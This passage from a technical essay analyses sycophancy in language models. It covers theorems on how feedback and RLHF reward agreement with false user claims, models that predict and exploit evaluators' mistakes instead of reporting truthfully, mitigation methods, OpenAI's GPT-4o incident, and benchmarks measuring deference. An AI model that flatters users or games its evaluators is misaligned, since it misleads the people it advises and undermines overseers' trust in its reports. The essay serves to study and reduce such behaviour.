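Here α is the share of cases that are hard, ε is how far the labels on those cases deviate from an even split, and γ is the loss from using the wrong world's policy, averaged over all cases. On the cases that are not hard, the two worlds agree, and each label is equally likely to go either way.

The bound comes from adding up the evidence that the labels provide. κ(ε) measures how much one label on a hard case helps to tell the worlds apart. It is the KL divergence, in nats, between a label that favours one answer with probability ½ + ε and one that favours it with probability ½ − ε. Only a share α of the labels fall on hard cases, so n labels provide at most nακ(ε) nats of evidence.

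Suppose 1% of bakery plans are hard and the labels on them split 60 to 40. Then α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and κ is about 0.081. The loss is at least 11% of γ after 1,000 labels and at least 0.4% of γ after 5,000. Because this lower bound falls quickly as labels accumulate, the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", is stronger than the theorem justifies.

Gaikwad then gives the developer a flag that marks every hard case. The developer asks for labels only on flagged cases and follows the majority. To bring the expected loss down to η, this takes

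T = ln(γ/η) / 2ε² labels, from about T/α cases

For a loss of 1% of γ, the developer needs 230 labels but must search about 23,000 cases to find enough hard ones. Without the flag, people would have to label all 23,000 to get the same 230 useful labels. Knowing where the feedback is biased therefore saves 99% of the labelling but doesn't shorten the search. If the flag misses half the hard cases, the search takes twice as long.

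However, Gaikwad's description of the feedback doesn't match the proof. In the description, labels on hard cases favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. For example, raters might have to choose between praise and criticism of a plan. In the world where praise is better, 60% choose praise. In the world where criticism is better, 40% choose criticism, so 60% again choose praise. The developer therefore can't tell the worlds apart, however many labels it collects. If a mistake is equally bad in both worlds, the developer can never guarantee a loss below γ/2. The flag doesn't help, because labels on flagged cases are just as uninformative.

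The proof instead compares labels that lean towards praise in one world with labels that lean towards criticism in the other. This models weak feedback, and a developer can learn the truth from enough of it. The written description models sycophancy better because it fits raters who like praise whether or not the plan deserves it. With such raters, knowing where the bias lies helps only if the developer has another source of evidence about those plans, such as an accountant or the bakery's later results.

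### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

Evaluators may also be right in training and wrong only later, like the engineer who would miss subtle faults in code. This possibility is central to the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. They asked how to train a capable AI system to report what it knows, including facts its developers can't observe. An honest reporter answers with what it thinks most likely, whereas an *evaluation simulator* answers with what the evaluator would believe.

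Suppose evaluators mark a model's verdicts on 1,000 bakery plans, and the model can tell exactly which plans are viable:

| The evaluators | Honest reporter's score | Simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Are right about every plan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always miss one kind of flaw, which 20 plans have | 980 | 1,000 |
| Make 20 mistakes at random | 980 | 980 |

Mistakes that follow a pattern favour the simulator, but random ones don't, because it can't predict them. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluators make *learnable* mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the evaluators' verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

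Their impossibility theorem concerns the top row. The evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method is *indifferent* between models that do equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that such a method may produce the simulator. They consider a model whose only goal is to match the evaluator and which does this well everywhere. This model gets a perfect score in training, so an indifferent method may produce it, and it would then repeat the evaluator's mistakes after training.

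This argument depends mostly on indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define as the developers not knowing which of the two models training will produce. But real training may well favour one. A simulator has to model the evaluators as well as the bakery plans, which could make it harder to learn. On the other hand, language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, mistakes included, and may already be good at predicting what people believe.

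Several other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it really is: the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question is unambiguous, and the evaluators reason correctly from what they can see. These assumptions make an impossibility result stronger, because it holds even under favourable conditions.

Some restrictions narrow the results. The theorem on learnable mistakes assumes that an answer affects only the model's reward, which is doubtful for an assistant whose advice decides whether the baker signs a lease. The definition of honesty also covers only single best guesses, not answers that give probabilities. Statisticians have scoring rules that make honest probabilities the best report, but the evaluator can apply them only after learning what happened.

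One way around the theorem is to find out the facts that evaluators can't yet check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers could only infer from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A developer could train a model on old bakery plans whose results are now known. This leaves fewer facts that evaluators can't check, though Friedl and colleagues expect that some will always remain.

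Another way is to reward something besides behaviour. If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal states, they could reward answers that match those beliefs. The honest reporter and the simulator would then earn different rewards even where their answers agree. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work but offer no solution. Researchers would also need to be confident that the method reads beliefs correctly on questions where nobody can check the answer.

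Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to AI systems that would answer questions without pursuing goals of their own, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed.

### An assistant that misunderstands approval

In the arguments so far, the learner makes the best possible use of its feedback. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *Epistemic Traps* that a learner with a wrong model of how approval works can remain sycophantic even when honest answers win more approval. They use Berk–Nash rationalizability, a framework from economics for agents that act sensibly on a wrong model of the world. In this framework, a behavior can persist if it produces evidence that seems to justify it.

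Suppose the assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct her. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The assistant, however, assumes that a single number θ governs both: agreement wins approval with probability θ, and correction with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent the possibility that users like both kinds of answer. If it agrees in a share s of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

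θ* = s p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H)

It then agrees if θ* is above ½ and corrects if θ* is below ½.

Take users who approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. An assistant that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that corrections would win only 40%. It goes on agreeing and never discovers the 80%. An assistant that always corrects infers that agreement would win 20%, and goes on correcting. The tipping point is at 75%: an assistant that agrees more often than that will end up always agreeing. Other approval rates give other patterns:

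| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | With the one-number model | With an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 80% | Keeps whichever habit it has | Corrects |
| 80% | 60% | Keeps whichever habit it has | Agrees |
| 30% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |
| 70% | 40% | Agrees | Agrees |

An assistant with an accurate model is honest whenever correction gets more approval than agreement. With the one-number model, it is certain to be honest only if correction gets approval more than half the time and agreement less than half. But the model's error can also protect honesty, as in the third row, where an assistant that already corrects people continues to do so even though agreement would get more approval.

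The trap can exist only if the developer collects ratings of single answers, such as thumbs up or down, because users may then like both agreeing and correcting answers, or neither. If people instead see one of each side by side and pick the better one, one wins exactly when the other loses, so p_H = 1 − p_S and the one-number model is correct.

Balanced data is enough to avoid this problem, even with single ratings. If half the answers agree with the user and half correct the user, θ* is below ½ exactly when correction gets more approval. This cause of sycophancy is therefore a fault of training rather than a limit, because a developer can remove it by making the model try both kinds of answer. Xu and colleagues recommend a deeper remedy, designing the model's assumptions so that it can distinguish agreement from accuracy.

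They also report that six families of language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, followed the predicted patterns in behavioural experiments. But the theory assumes the one-number belief and does not derive it from how developers train assistants, so evidence that training produces the belief would have to come from elsewhere.

### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a conflict inside the model itself. *Hallucination* usually means that a model confidently states something false or unsupported. Karpowicz treats the parts of a language model, such as the attention heads that select relevant words, as bidders in an auction. Each holds some knowledge and competes to influence the answer, and each receives credits or charges, known as *transfers*, for its contribution. He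 asks for a way of combining their reports that meets four conditions:

- Every component does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully, whatever the others report.
- The transfers add up to zero.
- Every component with relevant knowledge at least breaks even.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

The theorem states that no method can meet all four when the components *contest* a fact, which happens when all of them hold the same relevant fact.

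A case with two components shows why. Let G be the value of the answer, and let each reported fact add 1 to it. According to an established result in economics, truthful reports and the best answer require each component's payoff to equal G plus an amount that depends only on the other component's report. The two payoffs add up to 2G plus those two amounts. But if the transfers cancel out, the payoffs must add up to G. Both totals can be correct only if G is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one report.

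If the components know different facts, G splits, because each report adds 1 regardless of the other. If they know the same fact, G is 0 when neither reports it and 1 when either or both do. G could split only if its values for "both" and "neither" had the same sum as its values for "only the first" and "only the second". These sums are 1 and 2, so balanced transfers are impossible.

The result depends on how strict these demands are. Economists have long known how to balance the transfers if truth-telling only has to be best on average, assuming that the others also tell the truth and that their knowledge is independent. It is also unclear why the transfers inside a language model should balance. In an auction, somebody has to pay any shortfall, but attention heads don't exchange money. Karpowicz interprets the balance as a ban on producing more confidence than the components supplied, but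 the theorem would hold without this interpretation.

The condition about contested facts is also hard to meet. With three components, an obstruction requires a single fact that all three hold. Facts shared by only two components cause no obstruction, even if every pair shares one. In a model with many components, one component that lacks the fact can be enough to absorb the imbalance.

Karpowicz also proves versions of the theorem for components that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In both, the combined answer is more confident than the separate contributions justify, under a chosen method of accounting for them. He points out that this excess depends on how one divides the model into parts, that it can change while the model's output stays the same, and that it does not make an answer false. The theorem therefore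 doesn't show that language models must state falsehoods.

Karpowicz's opening example involves a more familiar conflict. A user asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model knows only that they took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement. It could invent an agreement, or say what it knows and admit it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz counts the second reply as a compromise because it "may appear irritating and unsatisfying" compared with the invention. But that reply is honest, truthful, and as helpful as the model's knowledge allows, so it gives up only the user's approval.

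## How training enlarges a small preference for agreement

The user Karpowicz describes may be irritated by an honest "I don't know". If the people who rate answers also dislike that reply, even slightly, training can give the model a strong habit of avoiding it.

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a *reward model* that gives higher scores to the kinds of answers people preferred. Training then pushes the assistant towards high scores. To keep it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, the developer also penalises distance from the *base policy*, the model's distribution over answers before preference training. For each prompt x, the objective is

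maximise E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) D(π‖π_base)

Here r is the reward for answer y, π is the new distribution over answers, and D is the KL divergence, with natural logarithms. The number β is the strength of training: the larger it is, the less the penalty matters. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In effect, training multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward, then rescales. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

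### One prompt, worked through

Suppose the baker says that her sales will cover the rent, which is false. The base policy agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her otherwise. An agreeing answer earns one more unit of reward than a correction, and β is 2:

| Answer | Share before training | Multiplied by | Result | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 20% | e² = 7.39 | 1.48 | 65% |
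| Corrects | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 35% |

The new policy is 0.47 nats, or 0.68 bits, from the base policy.

A unit of reward is a moderate preference. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a rater picks one answer over the other. One unit means that raters pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time. Training at strength β then multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the raters' odds raised to the power β. Starting from 20%, agreement ends up at:

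| Raters who pick the agreeing answer | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 14% | 8% | 3% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% |
| 73% | 40% | 65% | 97% | over 99% |

At strength 10, a 55–45 preference for agreement is enough to raise the model's agreement with the false claim from 20% to 65%. If the preference is 55–45 against agreement, the same training nearly eliminates it.

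### What a KL budget limits

A developer might hope that the KL penalty keeps sycophancy in check. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows how far it can. For any kind of answer B,

|π(B) − π_base(B)| ≤ √(D/2)

with D in nats. In the baker's example, a divergence of 0.47 nats allows the share of agreeing answers to move by at most 48.7 percentage points. It actually moved by 44.9.

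The bound applies equally to good and bad changes. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty limits how far a policy moves, while the reward determines the direction. A model that never agreed with the baker's false claim would be 0.32 bits from the base policy, less than half as far as the sycophantic one. So any budget that permits the sycophantic policy also permits a completely truthful one.

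A tight KL budget can limit how honest training makes a model if the base policy is already sycophantic. Suppose the base policy agrees with a false claim 90% of the time and the budget is 0.1 nats. Pinsker's inequality implies that training can't bring agreement below about 68%, and the exact minimum is about 74%. But the developer chose both the budget and the starting model, and can change them.

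A small average divergence is also weak protection against agreement with false claims. If one prompt in a hundred contains a false claim and the policy changes only on those prompts, agreement on them can rise from 20% to 65% while the average divergence stays under 0.005 nats.

In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty measures how far training moves the model from a base policy that has already read the prompt, so it does not limit how much an answer can reveal about the prompt. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) describes a version in which the penalty does set such a limit. It replaces the base policy with a single distribution over answers that ignores the prompt. If that distribution is chosen to minimize the average penalty, the average penalty equals the mutual information between prompt and answer, and training becomes a rate-distortion problem. Suppose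 two prompts are equally likely, and one needs "yes" and the other "no". Perfect answers would incur an average penalty of 1 bit in this version, but no penalty in ordinary RLHF if the base policy already answers both correctly.

### Which behaviours grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how much any behaviour changes. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

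change in the share of answers with g = 1 is Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high exponentiated reward. For the baker's prompt the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1) = 1.02, and dividing by Z = 2.28 gives the same 44.9 points.

The factor 0.2 × 0.8 matters because training can reweight only answers that the base policy already gives. If the base policy agreed with the false claim in 0.1% of its answers, the same reward and strength would raise agreement only to about 0.7%. A model that rarely agrees with a false claim before training is therefore well protected, at least while training is moderate.

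When training is weak, agreement changes by roughly β times its covariance with the reward, where β is the strength of training, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. When training is strong, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in twenty corrections is excellent and scores 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement rises from 20% to 26% at β = 1, then falls to 8% at β = 2 because the excellent corrections now make up most of the answers.

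A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers from the base policy and showing the user only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching formula for this *best-of-N* method. If U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and ties don't occur, the change is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Suppose every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction. The user then sees a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so the probability of seeing an agreeing answer is 1 − 0.8^N. It rises from 20% with one answer to 36% with two, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so these figures would be the same if agreeing answers scored only a hundredth of a unit higher.

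### From raters' choices to rewards

The reward model gets its bias toward agreement from the raters' comparisons. The experiments on truth and approval address whether raters do prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by taking the log odds that raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one, averaged over every such pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and there is enough data, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

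Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose four in five agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the rest are crude flattery and win only 5% of the time. Agreement wins 53% of comparisons, but the average log odds, which determine the average difference in score, are −0.09 because raters dislike the crude flattery so much.

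This protects the user only if training is very weak. At strength 2, agreement still rises from 20% to 41%, because training nearly eliminates crude flattery but makes tactful flattery more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would miss the increase.

Raters' choices may also not fit the formula, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the raters' average bias favours agreement but the fitted reward doesn't. They prove that the reward will also favour agreement if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error.

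They also suggest that bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person shares the prompt's misconceptions. An independent rater is less likely to believe that the baker's sales will cover her rent. They haven't tested this conjecture, but it is worrying for chatbots, because the users themselves click thumbs up or down.

### How often the reward favours agreement

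Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval to find out how common such rewards are. The test draws on factual question sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored all the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, even though they ranged in size from 0.4 billion to about 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

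They then tested whether the gap predicts how sycophancy changes when a model is optimized for the reward. They sorted prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N to a separate model based on Llama 3. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. A version of the model trained with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

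The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher. The paper's list of templates includes one where the user suggests the correct answer, so some of the rewarded agreement may have been correct. On most prompts, corrections scored higher than agreement, so optimising the reward would make the model more truthful there. The reward models are also small and old, and current assistants train on other signals as well.

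### The smallest correction and its price

Shapira and colleagues then ask for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, among all those that agree with false claims no more often than the base policy does. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can get it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

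Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the baker's example, the penalty is ½ log(e²/1) = 1, which cancels the bonus for agreement, so the model again agrees 20% of the time.

The penalty changes only the split between agreeing and correcting answers. Within each group, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF gave them. Suppose half the base policy's answers in each group are clearly written, and clear writing also earns one unit of reward. At strength 2, RLHF raises the share of clear answers from 50% to 88%. With the penalty, the share is still 88%, while agreement stays at 20%.

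The average reward falls by 0.45 units, because the model gives up the bonus on 45% of its answers. The corrected policy is also closer to the base policy, which saves 0.24 units of KL penalty, so the full objective falls by 0.21. In general, the loss is

(1/β) D(p‖p*)

where p is the share of agreeing answers under the base policy, p* is the share under ordinary RLHF, and D compares the two yes/no distributions. The loss is large only if RLHF would have made the model much more sycophantic.

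All of this lost reward was a bonus for telling the baker that her sales would cover her rent. The two-target inequality still limits how welcome a truthful one-word reply can be, but the mathematics of RLHF does not require a developer to amplify her wish for that answer.

The penalty can also reduce agreement below the base policy's level. A penalty of 2 would reduce it to about 3%. Developers can therefore correct this source of sycophancy, so it is not a limit.

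Correcting it in practice is harder. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that detects agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the program's errors, for instance by endorsing a claim through selective emphasis. The developer must also know which claims are false. If nobody knows, training is again limited by what feedback can convey.

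A rougher correction might not need that knowledge. Suppose the reward model gives agreement the same bonus whether the user is right or wrong. A developer could ask the same yes/no question twice, with the user favouring "yes" once and "no" once, and measure how much the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" changes. Half that change is the bonus, which the developer could then subtract from the score of every agreeing answer. But if the bonus varies between prompts, a flat penalty will leave some flattery in place and make the model contradict some users who are right.

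### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Another approach replaces human ratings. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec invented for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The model answers the same question 64 times, and each response also predicts how the answers will divide. An answer k earns

log(share of responses that gave k / predicted share)

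where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions. Each response also loses points if its prediction is far from the actual division.

Suppose the baker insists that her sales will cover the rent, and 24 of the 64 responses disagree with her. If every response predicts that 25% will disagree, disagreement scores log(0.375/0.25) = 0.41 and agreement scores log(0.625/0.75) = −0.18. Disagreement scores higher because it is more common than predicted, even though it is the minority view.

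An honest answer is evidence of what the other responses are likely to conclude, since they all come from the same model, but an answer that merely echoes the user isn't. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* includes a proof that, in a large enough group with accurate predictions, echoes score lower on average than honest answers, even if many of the other responses are echoes. When all the responses are honest, the average score for answers equals the mutual information between one response and the model's underlying distribution of answers, given another response.

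Like mutual information, the score is the same for a model that is always honest and one that always says the opposite of what it believes. Training avoids the second outcome because it starts from a mostly honest model, and any mixture of the two behaviors scores lower. The score also measures honesty rather than truthfulness, so training on it would preserve mistakes that the model sincerely believes.

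In the main experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true/false questions and tested it on 100 others. The share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy on questions where the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy on questions without one fell by two points.

The method was less reliable on other models. On the same test, sycophancy barely changed for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. All five models tested held their positions longer under repeated pressure, though the improvement was statistically significant for only three. No training run was repeated, so chance may explain some of the differences.

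The theory doesn't fully explain the successes either. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full score, even though it gives the model no direct reason to answer honestly, whereas rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer to everything. Ordinary training on correct answers, with synthetic user opinions added, reduced sycophancy to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is most attractive where correct answers are scarce.

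### Separating pressure from evidence

A single reward for agreement can't distinguish a model that gives in to a user from one the user has rightly persuaded. Mohsin and colleagues built a reward that distinguishes the two cases. For each question, they wrote two sets of evidence supporting opposite conclusions, then added a user who always pushed for the same conclusion. The user might be a student, an experienced economist or a Nobel laureate.

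The reward is higher when an answer stays close to the one the model gave for the same evidence without any pressure, and when the model switches sides after the evidence does. Other terms penalise vague hedging and agreement with the user's opinion, and reward correct answers in mathematics and physics.

The researchers then tested five models on SycophancyEval, which uses forms of pressure that were absent from the training data. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on every model. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 71.5% to 55%. However, all five models still followed the wrong suggestion more than half the time.

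In the paper's own tests of seven models, the share of answers that held steady under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. These gains are small because the models were already steady. The first stage of training, which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on answers written without pressure, reduced its steadiness on factual questions under the strongest pressure from 95% to 81%. The second stage, which used the new reward, then raised it to 97%.

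Training against appeals to authority reduced only some kinds of sycophancy. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended advice, the models offered less empty validation but were no better at challenging a user's framing of a problem or moral position.

The target may also be slightly too strict. Mohsin and colleagues want a model to give the same answer whoever is asking, so their reward would train it to ignore an economist's opinion about economics, even though that opinion is evidence.

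### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weights on these signals shape the models' behavior. In April 2025, an update added a signal based on users' clicks. According to the company, this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

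The exponential formula shows how this could happen. OpenAI has not published its numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that the main signal subtracts half a unit for agreeing with a false claim and users' clicks add one unit. Suppose also that the model initially agrees 20% of the time and that the strength is 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have 20%, the total effect is −0.2 and agreement falls to 14%. If each has half the weight, the total effect is +0.25 and agreement rises to 29%.

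The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each change looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have produced sycophancy. Rewards add, so their effects on the odds of agreement multiply. Three changes that would each raise agreement from 20% to 27% would together raise it to 46%, so a developer who tested them one at a time could easily underestimate the total.

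The company's launch process did not test for sycophancy. Two days after finishing the release, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, then withdrew the update.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would do little for users who never find out that the flattery was wrong. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the clicks, so their exact contribution is unknown.

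OpenAI later used a correction much like a penalty for agreement when it trained GPT-5. It scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the company's description, quoted in the essay *GPT-5s Are Alive*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Such a penalty works only on the behaviour its score detects, and Vennemeyer and colleagues still found excessive praise in replies from a later model, GPT-5.4.

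## Measuring how far a user's opinion moves the answer

A sycophancy score has to separate deference from justified updating, such as raising the estimate for a confident baker's plan from 10% to about 14%. A test that counted every change of answer as sycophancy would penalise justified updating too.

One natural measure of how much the opinion matters is the *conditional mutual information*

I(V;A|E) = H(A|E) − H(A|E,V)

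where V is the view the user states, A is the answer and E is the evidence the assistant has. It is the average number of bits that the answer reveals about the user's view to someone who already knows the evidence.

Suppose a researcher shows an assistant the same hopeless plan many times. Half the messages express belief in the plan and half express doubt. An honest assistant always answers "hopeless":

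| The assistant | Believers who hear "viable" | Doubters who hear "viable" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user's view | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Echoes the user half the time | 50% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Always echoes the user | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Contradicts the user half the time | 0% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Always contradicts the user | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The measure doesn't show whether the answer moves toward the user's view or away from it, or how far it moves. An assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly would tell confident bakers 14% and doubtful ones 3%. Each number identifies the user's view with certainty, so this assistant would also score 1 bit.

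Conditional mutual information is also hard to estimate. Nearly every long answer is unique, so researchers must first reduce answers to something simpler, such as a verdict or a probability, and they miss any effect of the user's view on the wording they discard. Small samples, on the other hand, inflate the estimate. If an assistant ignores the user's view and its answers fall evenly into 20 bins, a sample of 100 answers will typically give an estimate of about 0.16 bits by chance.

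In real conversations, the user's view is also correlated with the evidence. Confident bakers, for example, may have better plans in ways they never mention. Researchers therefore usually change only the stated view and keep everything else the same. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) defines sycophancy counterfactually for this reason. Its score compares how readily a model agrees when the prompt leans one way and when it leans the other, with the facts unchanged.

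### The same belief from somebody else

*BASIL* adds a control for the evidence an opinion provides. It asks a model for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, then asks again after saying that a named stranger believes in the outcome, and again after saying that the user does. Any shift beyond the one caused by the stranger's belief counts as sycophancy.

Suppose a model is asked whether a bakery will survive if its landlord cuts the rent. It gives a probability of 60% when the prompt includes no opinion, 65% when "Anna" is said to believe the bakery will survive, and 75% when the user is said to believe it. In log odds, Anna's belief raises the answer by 0.21, and attributing the belief to the user instead raises it by a further 0.48.

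The team also uses Bayes' rule to check the answers against the model's own probabilities. If the model gives the bakery a 50% chance of surviving before it learns of the rent cut, and puts the chance of a rent cut at 60% if the bakery survives and 30% if it fails, its answer should be 67%. The model's answer was 7 points too low without the user's opinion and 8 points too high with it.

The researchers used three kinds of question: how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is socially acceptable. When they asked directly for a probability, the average shifts in log odds were:

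| Model | Shift from a third party's belief | Further shift if the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A further shift of 1.16 would turn 50% into 76%, while a shift of 0.07 would turn it into 52%. GPT-4o-mini moved further in total than Phi-4 (0.40 compared with 0.29), but most of its movement also occurred when the belief was attributed to a stranger, so the control changes the ranking.

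The comparison with Bayes' rule is less informative. When a model's answer was too high and the user's belief raised it, the error usually grew, for example by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini. When the answer was too low, the error shrank by about the same amount. This is largely arithmetic, since raising a number that is too high increases its error. The Bayesian figure also leaves out any evidence the user's opinion provides, so even a justified change in the answer can count as an error.

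The third-party control assumes that a user's belief is no better evidence than a stranger's. That assumption is reasonable for questions about other people's conversations, but a baker probably knows more about her own bakery than Anna does. The gap between users and strangers can also shrink for the wrong reason, because the model shifts more for strangers. When the team trained the smallest Llama to give its own most Bayesian answers in all three conditions, the extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for strangers rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift for users fell by only a third.

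### A slope for expressed confidence

Users rarely ask a model for a probability, and the one it gives when asked may not match the confidence its ordinary prose conveys. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) therefore measured the confidence conveyed by the prose. They took 349 claims, such as one about social media and teenagers' anxiety, and had two language models write roughly 32 realistic messages about each, some sceptical, some neutral and some convinced.

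The same two models then read each message and each reply. They estimated what odds a person who wrote those words would accept in a bet on the claim. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

logit(c) = α + β logit(v)

where v is the confidence that the user's message conveys, c is the confidence that the reply conveys, and logit means log odds. The Pander Score is the average β, multiplied by 100. A score of zero means that the reply doesn't follow the user's opinion, and a negative score means that it moves the other way, so this measure does distinguish deference from contrarianism.

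Suppose a model conveys 30% confidence in a claim when the user seems undecided. With a score of 28, the model conveys 44% confidence to a user who seems 90% sure and 19% to one who seems 10% sure. With a score of 1, it stays within about half a percentage point of 30% for both users.

The researchers allow for rational updating by choosing claims on which a user's opinion should carry almost no weight, and by dropping messages that contain new evidence. They also scored instructions separately from conversation, since following an instruction's premise is often right. A student who wants talking points for a debate doesn't need the model to dispute her side. A doctor who asks for a report justifying a discharge does need to hear that the symptoms look serious. The score includes only instructions where the truth matters in this way. In August 2026, the leading models of eight developers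 scored:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Inkling | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models tested deferred more when given instructions. A model can object and still do the task. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the claim's number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the claim.

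An overall score near zero can hide movement in both directions. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored −8 on contested social science but 17 on moral claims. Scores also depend on which model wrote the messages. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini wrote them than when Gemini 3 Flash did. The models' rankings hardly changed, so they are more reliable than the claim that any particular model doesn't pander.

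The models' estimates of confidence agreed fairly well with people's, correlating with the typical human rating at 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for users' messages. But Botas and colleagues point out that a model that never changed its position on anything would get a perfect score.

### Less sycophantic or just stubborn?

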